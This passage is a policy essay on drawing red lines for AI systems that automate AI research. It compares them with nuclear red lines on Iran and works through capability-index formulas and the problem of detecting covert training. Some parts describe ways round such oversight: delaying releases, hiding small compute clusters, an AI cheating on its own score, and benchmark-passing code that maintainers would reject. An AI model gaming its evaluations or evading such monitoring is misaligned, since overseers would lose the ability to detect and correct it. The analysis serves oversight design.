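Nuclear limits are a useful comparison because they also restrict a capability with legitimate uses. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enriching it to between 3 and 5 percent makes fuel for most power reactors, and the same machines can enrich it further, to about 90 percent, for use in a bomb. A state can instead extract plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). With either material, it must then build a working warhead (weaponization), and it may test it.

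A declarer can draw a line at any of these stages. Altman and Miller studied this choice, and the history of nuclear programs includes examples of lines drawn at each one.

| Line | Its attraction | A way around it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enrichment or reprocessing | Simple to state, and early enough to leave time | Claim a civilian right to fuel, or build in secret | Iran enriched through years of demands to stop |
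| A cap on enrichment level | Inspectors can measure it | Go slightly over, or pile up material just below | Pakistan and the 5 percent limit |
| A cap on the stockpile | Relates to the amount a bomb needs | Convert material to another form, and add machines | Iran after 2012 |
| No weaponization | Few innocent explanations | Work in small, hidden laboratories | Iran's secret weapons work before 2003 |
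| No test | Detectable from far away, with an obvious meaning | Never test, or call the test peaceful | Israel; India in 1974 |

The early lines leave time to respond but also apply to states that don't want a bomb. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, points out that Japan has accumulated bomb material without deciding to build a bomb. He adds that an early line can backfire, because a state that has crossed it is presumed guilty and has less reason to stop. Drawing the line at a test avoids this problem. A test also settles any doubt about whether the weapon works, as North Korea's failed tests showed.

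Lebovic argues that waiting for a nuclear test need not mean acting too late, because a country would probably still need a long period of trial and error before it could deliver a weapon. That is reassuring about Iran, but the argument depends on this last stage being slow.

Hymans and Gratias found that the American and Israeli red lines on Iran reflected a disagreement about whether Iran would test a bomb before building an arsenal. President Obama's line was "no nuclear weapon," and Prime Minister Netanyahu's was "no nuclear weapons capability." Netanyahu's line was based on the view that having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb was practically equal to having a bomb, since Iran could build one without testing it. Obama's was based on the assumption that Iran would test first. Hymans and Gratias judged an untested Iranian arsenal very unlikely and therefore thought Obama's line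 easier to defend. The choice between the two lines thus depended on a forecast of what Iran would do in the final stage of building a weapon.

Drawing a red line at one stage can also suggest that the others are permitted. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that by singling out enrichment above 90 percent, the Obama administration gave the impression that it would tolerate work on warhead design.

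Lebovic's broader complaint is that capability lines distract from intentions. During the Cold War, American hawks and doves argued for decades about missile counts and treaty loopholes when they really disagreed about what Soviet leaders wanted. The argument faded once Moscow accepted intrusive inspections and deep cuts, although the structure of its nuclear forces had barely changed. He is right that a number can't settle an argument about motives. But good motives are less of a safeguard in AI research, since a company might mean well and still lose control of what it builds. This is a reason to keep capability lines for AI even if they worked poorly for Iran.

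### How Iran worked around the lines

At the United Nations in September 2012, Netanyahu used a marker to draw his line on a chart of a cartoon bomb. He placed it just before the point at which Iran would have enough 20 percent enriched uranium for one weapon, which analysts put at roughly 240 kilograms in gas form. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, treats the episode as a threat of military action.

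Iran kept producing uranium enriched to 20 percent, but it stayed under Netanyahu's limit by converting much of the gas into an oxide for reactor fuel. Meanwhile, it installed thousands more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, including a more advanced type. Iran had respected the line, yet it could now make bomb material faster than when Netanyahu drew it.

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to cap uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent and keep only a small stockpile. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the caps. *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller 2021) reports that by December 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 percent, just short of weapons grade, and experimenting with uranium metal. It could probably have produced enough material for a bomb in about a month. Every president since George W. Bush had kept military options open, but while Iran was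 years or many months from a bomb, none had needed to decide exactly what would trigger their use.

Iran's gradual advance continued. In *Blocking the Breakout*, Noronha (2024) cites a July 2024 American intelligence report, which concluded that Iran had put itself in a better position to build a bomb if it chose to. Noronha was still urging Washington to identify and declare a red line.

In 2025 Washington declared several limits on Iranian uranium enrichment in quick succession, and Iranian officials could not have known from these statements which one it would enforce. That spring President Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, proposed letting Iran enrich up to 3.67 percent, but less than 24 hours later he demanded no enrichment at all, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Will an Iran Deal Make Nuclear Proliferation Great Again*. On 7 May Trump and Vice President Vance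 repeated that demand and threatened military action, as FDD's *Any Iranian Enrichment Gives Tehran a Path to Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports. Yet a written American proposal in June reportedly allowed some enrichment for a time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment*.

American forces struck Iran's main enrichment sites that same month. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy*, written in 2026, judges that the attack severely damaged the plants but did not weaken Iran's determination to keep a nuclear program. By then, Trump had sent envoys to demand that Iran permanently give up enrichment or face another attack, possibly a much larger one. Fourteen years after Netanyahu's speech, the red line had moved from Iran's stockpile to enrichment itself, and its purpose had changed from deterring Iran to compelling it to stop enriching.

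### Why "none" is easier to hold than "some"

A limit of zero is easier to agree on than a limit that permits some amount. Schelling's example was poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War largely kept off the battlefield. Under a rule of "some gas," both sides would have to agree, in the middle of a war, on how much, where and against whom. "No gas" avoids those questions, and enemies can arrive at it without talking because each can see that the other would also notice it. It also makes salami tactics, or eroding a limit in small steps, harder because even a small first use openly breaks the rule.

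A ban on all enrichment has the same advantage. One working centrifuge is enough to prove a violation, whereas a cap requires inspectors to keep measuring. FDD supports zero because any enrichment gives Iran a path to a weapon. The Arms Control Association considers zero both unnecessary and unrealistic. Both could be right, since a line can be easy to monitor and still require more than the target will ever give up. "No gas" held partly because the armies were not using gas when the restraint began, whereas Iran had been enriching for nearly two decades.

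Exceptions also weaken a line drawn at "none." On 22 June 2026 the United States announced a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, and *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* (Nephew, 2026) examines whether it will lead to enrichment there. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Trump Set a Nuclear Precedent with Iran. Now He Must Enforce It* had urged Trump to forbid enrichment by any new country. If Washington allows one country to enrich uranium and bombs another for doing so, the line becomes "none for countries we distrust," which invites argument about which countries those are.

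### "No AI in AI research" is already behind us

The equivalent of "no gas" would be a ban on using AI in AI research, but the leading companies began doing this some time ago. An OpenAI employee told Scribner (2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*) that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. METR estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

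AI is also quickly reaching the lines just beyond "none." Anthropic had a language model sort the company's coding problems by difficulty and measured how many its coding tool, Claude Code, could solve. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the share it solved of open-ended problems, where even the criteria for success were unclear, rose from under 20 percent in September 2025 to 76 percent in May 2026. A line drawn at open-ended problems might reasonably have seemed to leave a safe margin in 2025, but most of that margin was gone eight months later.

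The line can still be set at zero only for things the companies haven't started doing. As far as outsiders can tell, people still decide when to start training a major new model and whether to release it. Prohibiting AI from making those decisions would therefore not require any company to undo anything.

Another possibility is to draw several lines. The Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer* (2026), in *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"), proposes five levels. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra limits. AI that optimizes toward a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs, and AI that forms its own hypotheses would face outside testing and limits on its resources. A company whose AI did most of the research would need a license and continuous audits. At the top level, governments would in principle ban unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement.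 A graded scheme answers Lebovic's worry about early lines, because a company that has crossed one boundary still has something to lose by crossing the next. But it also gives companies more boundaries to dispute, including vague ones such as "most of the research".

### Five candidate lines

The most direct red line is a ban on recursive self-improvement itself. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is trying to work out what such a line would mean, in a project it began in August 2026 with an $875,000 grant. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreement on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

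The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* adds to the usual definition a requirement that the system's changes to itself make it "meaningfully more capable." This differs in kind from routine development because the gains return to whatever produced them, so the line isn't arbitrary. But it is imprecise, and not only because of the word "meaningfully." Salvaggio asks what "self" refers to in self-improvement. If Claude writes most of the code for the next Claude while people choose the experiments, Claude may be improving itself, or Anthropic may be improving Claude with a very good tool. A company could also have one model improve a different one and deny that either was improving itself. And because the institute expects the loop to emerge gradually, even the company's own staff might not be able to say which day they crossed the line.

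In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson takes up the distinction for the institute and also asks which configurations need stronger safeguards. The question about configurations seems more promising. Whether a system is "capable of recursive self-improvement" is a judgment, but a company can write down what the system has access to and whose approval it needs, and an inspector can check both.

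Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is close to complete, because faster progress counts whichever part of the research AI has sped up, although the exemption for steady or slowing progress leaves one large gap. But it is arbitrary, as 5 percent enrichment was. Nothing changes at a factor of two, and METR's estimate of 1.97 shows how easily a company can end up so close to the line that people argue over the second decimal place. The threshold is also hard to verify without the company's private data.

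The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggested a limit on use. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use that model for frontier AI research, while everyone else could have access to it. First place is a natural stopping point, so this line is less arbitrary than most. Howard claims that "by definition" the frontier would not advance under his rule, but the second-ranked company could use the best model to build a better one, and the two companies could then take turns doing this. The leader could also work with its own second-best model, or release slightly weaker models to avoid the top rank. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether an engineer had used the model for research or for an ordinary product. Howard doesn't want AI progress slowed, and offered the rule as a test for companies that say they do.

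A fourth candidate limits how much of the research loop one system can run. The *Economic Observer* proposes separating the stages of research so that no single AI system could propose a change, make it and judge the result. This would make it harder for a system to cheat on its own score. The rule would be easier to check than a rate of progress because a company could record each system's permissions. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a single system. Two copies of the same model with different instructions would satisfy the rule's wording but might well share the same blind spots.

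The clearest red line may be a rule that no major training run starts without a named person's signed approval. Whether the person signed is a yes-or-no question, and current practice probably still complies with the rule. Unlike the Beijing scientists' wording, the rule ties approval to one identifiable event. An auditor could check signatures against the computers' records, although a signature doesn't show that the person understood what they were approving.

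This line's worst weakness is that it is incomplete. OpenAI has already largely automated its experimental runs, so the rule would have to apply only above a certain size, and a company could split its work into smaller runs. A company could also improve a finished model with better tools, or buy better training material. Outside companies now sell AI laboratories simulated workplaces where AI agents practice tasks, and AI agents increasingly help build them. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts this business at $10 billion. A declarer who chose this line would need to cover these routes, and would do better to declare it before the first company lets an AI system start a major run by itself.

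## Turning the line into a measurement

An auditor can check whether someone signed off on a training run by looking for the signature. Most other red lines on automated AI research depend on a measurement, and the choice of measurement can determine whether a company has crossed the line.

### The specification problem

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The other five came from large technology firms, a startup and nonprofits. Toward the end of each 40- to 60-minute interview, the interviewer asked whether automated AI research had any red lines that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

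A forecasting researcher described the central difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. Anyone can check a score on a named benchmark, but a model might reach that score and still be little help in building its successor. A red line at "autonomous self-improvement" is much closer to what people fear, but nobody knows how to measure it.

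Companies have mostly drawn their lines too vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. An explicit tolerance also lets outsiders see when a company later loosens it.

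The interviewees were divided on red lines. A researcher who had left a leading company called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." Another worried that a line set too early would hold back useful work and one set too late would not help. A third thought AI might reach any near-term threshold and expected that this would not matter much.

Almost all of them favored more transparency of some kind, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. Their suggestions included mandatory reports on how far automation had gone and more visibility into models that companies use only in-house. But transparency doesn't solve the specification problem, because someone has to decide what companies must report, and a government hasn't set a limit unless it says which report would lead it to act. A reporting duty would still be valuable, because most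 of the measurements discussed below need data that only the companies have.

The study is better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how many hold each one. Fewer than one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. One author did the thematic coding alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants into categories such as for or against red lines.

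Field and colleagues also asked which milestones would signal a rapid acceleration, and the answers show how quickly a concrete line can become outdated. A professor suggested a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Participants in four interviews mentioned METR's task horizon, which measures AI agents by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. By May 2026, Anterola and colleagues considered that measure nearly saturated because leading models could complete all but a few tasks in the test set. A threshold based on the rate of progress becomes outdated more slowly because it does not depend on a particular level of ability.

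### Five times the trend

Anterola and colleagues turn the companies' thresholds for automated AI research into a formula an outsider could apply. The formula needs a score for each model, a baseline and a recent rate of progress.

The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, builds by combining results from many benchmarks. A statistical model jointly estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so analysts can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score means nothing by itself. But a change in the slope of scores over time does mean faster or slower progress, and the formula uses only a ratio of slopes.

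The baseline, *r*₀, is the slope of a line fitted to a company's scores over a fixed past period. The paper suggests either 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic's policy used for a time, or 2024 alone, as in OpenAI's. The recent rate, *r*, compares the company's latest record-setting model with an earlier one:

*r* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two models' scores, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are their release dates. The company has crossed the line if *r*/*r*₀ is at least 5 and the two dates are at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, the analyst compares the newer model with an older one that meets the three-month requirement.

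The number five comes from OpenAI's threshold, which requires the faster pace to last for "several months." Anthropic's requires only a doubling. The two look far apart, but they can amount to the same quantity of extra progress:

- A company at five times its baseline for three months makes 15 months' worth of progress in 3, which is 12 months' worth extra.
- A company at twice its baseline for a year makes 24 months' worth in 12, which is also 12 months' worth extra.

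In general, the extra progress is the multiple minus one, times the duration. The result also holds if capability grows exponentially. After a time Δ, a company growing at rate *r* instead of its old rate *r*₀ is ahead of its old trend by a factor of *e* to the power (*r* − *r*₀)Δ. Doubling the rate for one year gives an exponent of *r*₀ × 1, and multiplying it by five for a quarter of a year gives the same exponent, 4*r*₀ × ¼.

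The two thresholds are equivalent only if "several months" means three and progress in 2024 was no faster than over the longer baseline. The equivalence also holds only for those exact durations. A company that ran at four times its baseline for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times what either threshold describes, without crossing the five-times line.

The proposal is deliberately lenient. Its common minimum is the trigger that requires the more advanced capabilities. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's task horizon. If that relationship still held, a company improving at five times a baseline of 16 points a year would be doubling its models' task horizon about every three weeks.

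### Claude Mythos and the models after it

Anterola and colleagues tried the formula on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 with a score of 161. Claude Opus 4.6 was only two months old, so they compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.5, whose score 134 days earlier was 145. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was the slope from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two is 2.66, a little over half the ratio the line requires. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

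Those scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organization, this version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the score rose 7 points on Anthropic's version and 5 on the public one. A company that supplies its own index could therefore change its measured speed by two-fifths, and no one outside the company could check it.

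The calculation can be rerun for later models using the public scores that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026. The latest Anthropic model on the list to set a company record is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, which scored 162.5. The most recent record-setter released at least three months before it is Opus 4.6, which scored 155.0. Anthropic therefore gained 7.5 points in 124 days, or 22.1 points a year. OpenAI's latest record-setter on the list, GPT-5.5 Pro, gained 6.6 points on GPT-5.2 Pro in 133 days, or 18.2 points a year. The table compares these rates with several defensible baselines.

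| Model | Index | Baseline | Baseline rate (points a year) | Recent rate (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.5 | 22.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public | Anthropic's record-setters in 2024 only | 12.0 | 22.1 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public | Best non-reasoning models, all companies | 6 | 22.1 | 3.7 |
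| GPT-5.5 Pro | Public | OpenAI's record-setters in 2024 only | 21.8 | 18.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Public | Best non-reasoning models, all companies | 6 | 18.2 | 3.0 |

No combination reaches five, so the choice of baseline would not have changed the verdict here. But it does affect whether OpenAI seems to be speeding up. OpenAI is moving three times as fast as the older industry trend, but appears to have slowed down since 2024. The difference comes largely from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December, and together they raised its record from 129 points to 143 in little more than four months, which made the 2024 baseline high.

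The worked example for Mythos has a similar weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a reasoning model too, and it came out in February 2025, after both suggested baseline periods had ended. If the baseline stops at the end of 2024, Fable 5's ratio rises from 1.4 to 1.8. With a threshold of two, like Anthropic's, a shift of that size could easily determine whether a model crosses it.

Short windows also make the ratio noisy. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a 90 percent range of 159.3 to 165.8 and Opus 4.6 a range of 153.3 to 156.6. The ratio is 2.4 using the ends of the ranges that are farthest apart and 0.5 using the ends that are closest together. Those are extreme combinations, but they suggest that we could not reliably distinguish an ordinary pace from a doubled one over four months. A factor of five is large enough to stand out from this noise, which counts in the proposal's favor.

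These scores don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came too late, though Willison was discussing both by mid-November. Under the formula, with the baseline of 15.5 points a year, an Anthropic model released on 17 November would have needed about 197 points to cross the line. Epoch AI's trend for the best model from any company reaches only 168 by that date.

### A baseline that moves

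The formula's baseline has to stay fixed. Suppose a company gains 10 points in one year, then 20, 40 and 80 in the next three. Progress in the fourth year is eight times as fast as in the first, well over the line of five. But if the analyst compares each year with the one before, the ratio is always two, and the company could keep doubling its speed every year without ever reaching the line.

Companies' public reassurances can have the same flaw. In June 2026 Anthropic described the research capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 as "on the expected trendline of improvement." In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model's ability to accelerate the company's research as "in line with current trends." Ten weeks later Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The statements are compatible, because a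 model can be on a trend that is getting steeper. But readers who took "on trend" to mean "far from the line" would have been misled.

Anthropic's actual threshold guards against this by comparing progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. This is the right comparison in principle, but no leading laboratory still works without AI, so nobody can observe that rate of progress any longer, and estimates of it become more speculative every year. A historical baseline is cruder, though everyone can look up the same numbers.

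Even with a fixed period, the numbers can change. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new benchmarks and models arrive, which shifts the scores of old models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one Epoch AI analysis and 153.1 in the September 2026 data. A declarer would have to specify which version of the index applies. Otherwise, both sides could recalculate it and argue over which result counts.

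Release dates are easier to manipulate. Suppose a company has a model that would just cross the line, with a gain of 30 points in 134 days. If the company waits another 30 days to release it, the same gain is spread over 164 days and the ratio falls from 5 to about 4.1. The company's researchers could still use the model during the delay. Anterola and colleagues recognize this problem and would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders usually do not know that date.

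The gap between internal and public dates may well grow. Of the 25 researchers in the interview study, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more systems with advanced coding or research abilities internal. Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models, announced on 30 November, makes the company appear slower by this measure, even if its research continues at full speed. A line that depends on release dates would reward a company for keeping its best models private, which is close to the opposite of what most of the line's supporters want.

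### Faster for what reason?

The formula measures how fast models improve, whatever the cause, but a red line on automated AI research concerns only improvement due to automation. A company could also improve its models faster by buying more chips, hiring more people or discovering a better technique.

The rate of improvement on the index has already more than doubled once. According to Epoch AI, the best scores rose by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That increase would satisfy the speed part of Anthropic's definition, but it began well before AI systems were doing most of the work in AI laboratories.

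Epoch AI found that, within the same few months, companies let models use more computing power when answering, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and had models write out their reasoning. Because these changes came together, the index cannot show how much each contributed. Another measure, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because companies had not directed their new training methods at such tasks.

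That result also suggests a problem with the index. If progress speeds up mainly on the kinds of task that companies train for, an index made of those tasks will exaggerate the general acceleration. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks. In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, its series of informal research updates, that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

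Anterola and colleagues offer two responses to the problem of attribution. An auditor could check whether benchmarks of AI research skill are also rising unusually fast and whether the company has suddenly used much more computing power. Or the declarer could ignore the cause, since faster progress raises the risk of cyberattacks and biological misuse regardless, and safeguards might need strengthening.

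Ignoring the cause makes the line much easier to check, but it turns a limit on automated research into a limit on the speed of all AI research. A company that crossed the line by building a new data center would face the same response as one whose AI had taken over its research. As a compromise, speed alone could trigger an investigation, and the company would then have to show that automation was not responsible. It makes sense to place the burden of proof on the company because it has the records. But several causes usually work together, and a company could honestly attribute an acceleration to its chips when its AI systems had made that acceleration possible by using the chips better.

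### OpenAI's pretraining loss

It would be a mistake to put pretraining loss into the formula, although it shows a much larger acceleration. OpenAI published the history of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Using those data, METR (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That is well above the factor of five, and the pace has lasted longer than three months.

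Pretraining is the stage when a model learns to predict text, before its developer trains it to follow instructions or solve problems. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the word or fragment that comes next. The loss is the average of −log *p*. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that gave every correct word or fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which the models had not seen in training.

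The index scores finished models on tasks, so it includes what they gained from later training. A fall in loss does not convert into index points at any fixed rate. Much of the jump that came with reasoning models happened after pretraining, so it would hardly appear in the loss. A large improvement in prediction might not show up on the index until the company has finished the model, released it and had it tested. This delay may partly explain why OpenAI's pace on the public index looked unremarkable up to August.

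Under standard scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate loss to computing power, each further reduction in loss requires more computing power than the last. METR points out that one would therefore expect the fall in loss to slow down. This makes the acceleration more striking but does not show what caused it. Better algorithms, better data and much larger training runs could all contribute. OpenAI wrote that AI might bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Automation may therefore explain only part of the fall so far.

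As a trigger, loss has one advantage over the index. The company sees it during training, months before the public sees a model, so delaying a release would not delay the trigger. But loss still reflects research already done. The figures are also private, and they aren't comparable across companies because each company measures loss on different text. A regulator could make them more comparable by giving every company the same hidden text to test on, though it would have to keep that text out of the training data.

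### Measures that warn earlier

The index is the last of these signals to arrive. Anterola and colleagues note that a model's score reflects research done before that model existed. By the time the score crosses the line, the company already has a stronger assistant for the next round of research. Triggers based on the research process could give more notice.

The share of research tasks that AI performs is one such trigger. It can provide early warning, because a company hands over tasks before the resulting models appear. Small changes in the share can matter a great deal when it is already high. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast (Amdahl's law). Automating half of the work doubles the speed, 80 percent gives a factor of 5, and 95 percent gives a factor of 20. Real research would speed up less,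 because experiments take time and chips to run, however quickly they are designed.

Deciding what to count is difficult. Claude's share of Anthropic's new code, for example, is a poor guide to its share of the research, partly because people produce more code when it takes less effort. A company could also raise or lower the AI's measured share by dividing the same work into tasks differently. A line at "80 percent of research" would need an agreed list of tasks, weighted by how long they took people before AI, and the list would gradually become outdated as researchers' work changed.

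Researcher productivity rises before overall progress does, but nobody can measure the gain until staff already rely on the tools, so it can give early warning of faster progress but not of automation. Estimates of the gain also vary widely. In a July 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implies that coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's productivity. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at twelvefold, so the true figure could be far below or slightly above the tenfold gain that Cotra thought the company would need.

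Records of actual work may be more reliable than staff's impressions. In another METR note, Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR technical staff using Claude Code to see whether they could provide an upper bound on the time saved. An auditor could examine a company's transcripts in a similar way. But it would be odd to enforce a limit on productivity, because companies buy these tools to raise it, and an engineer who works faster on an ordinary product is doing nothing dangerous.

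Skill at choosing experiments may be the most informative early signal. In 15 of the interviews, participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to find having ideas harder. Two of them thought the real bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad ones. A researcher at a large technology company, who was waiting for better evidence of an intelligence explosion, said progress on a benchmark for judging ideas would be persuasive, especially if it carried over to new fields.

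About a year later, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) published such a test, *TasteVal*. It contains eight open-ended AI research tasks. The participant, human or AI, designs experiments and draws conclusions, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone. This separates judgment from programming ability. They compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, and found that the model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

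A line based on this skill could give early warning, since an evaluator can test a model before the company puts it in charge of choosing experiments. It also directly concerns the work that people still do. But the benchmark has only eight tasks, a company could train its models on similar ones, and success on a short exercise does not prove that a model could direct a research program for months. False alarms are therefore likely, so a high score would be better grounds for inspecting a laboratory than for shutting it down.

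Models are improving too quickly for a declarer to wait long before choosing a line. On the reported trend, models would have matched the best experts less than four months before reaching 2.3 times their level. A cautious declarer who set the line at half the experts' level would have gained about three months' notice. The five-times formula needs at least that long between two models to register a crossing.

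## Detecting a crossing that someone wants to hide

Most of the measurements discussed so far depend on the developer cooperating by letting evaluators test its models, reporting its figures honestly, or at least releasing its models so that others can score them. A developer that wants to cross a red line in secret will avoid doing these things. The declarer then has to find the work before anyone can measure it, which takes inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies.

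### Breakout and sneakout

Specialists on Iran's nuclear program make a similar distinction between a breakout, in which a state races to produce bomb material at plants that international inspectors already visit, and a "sneakout," in which it produces the material at a site they don't know about. *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail* (Nephew, 2019) argued that inspectors would spot an Iranian breakout within days. Since Iran knew this, Nephew thought a covert effort more likely, and wanted Washington to protect the inspectors' access rather than threaten force based on an estimate of how long a bomb would take.

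A sneakout in AI can happen at a site everyone knows about. Leading AI laboratories, like declared nuclear sites, are in known locations. But a company can train a model there and use it for its own research without releasing it, as many of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected, and outsiders may not learn that the model exists.

Nephew also noted that when Iran's president announced that the country would stop honoring some of its nuclear commitments, he did not threaten to reduce inspectors' access. Nephew thought this suggested that the announcement was mostly political signaling. Whoever declares limits on AI could use access in the same way. They could treat a refusal to admit inspectors, or to disclose an internal model, as a crossing in its own right, because a refusal is much easier to observe than a rate of progress.

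### What leaves a trace

Covert AI research is probably harder to find than a covert weapons program. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that data centers and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how few chips algorithmic research can need. It catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and calculates how much computing each one's original experiments used. About half could have been developed with eight or fewer H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Eight H100s fit in a single server. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed on one machine with less than a tenth of the computing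 power of one H100.

These figures understate what the research took, because published papers leave out failed experiments and Barnett did not count later work that tested the ideas in larger models. But researchers working under a limit could manage with less, so the figures are not a minimum. The hardware used for each innovation has roughly doubled every year, and on that trend the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s.

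Even 1,000 chips are hard to see from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of a data center disappear as it gets smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Strange for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
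| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Like a 12-meter container |

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single study for the claim that satellites can find facilities above 10 MW. In that study, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but half of the innovations Barnett studied each required no more than 1/1,250 of the chips in a 10 MW facility.

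Those estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which would roughly limit the size of the largest hidden cluster.

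*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed as a hiding place for a very large cluster and identifies maintenance as the main obstacle, because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair. The builders would also need pressure vessels, which few firms make, and cable-laying ships, whose movements outsiders can track.

A secret project would have good reasons to grow, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. Scher cites evidence that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on scale. To find out which of their ideas work, researchers eventually need a large cluster, where detection is more likely. This is a reason to draw red lines that restrict large training runs. A ban on small experiments would be nearly impossible to verify, and a project that stayed small to avoid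 detection would have trouble identifying its good ideas.

### When the researchers are AI systems

The people working on a hidden project leave traces too. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough that an intelligence agency could notice when a group of them changes jobs or stops publishing. Researchers also talk to friends, and some may object to the work.

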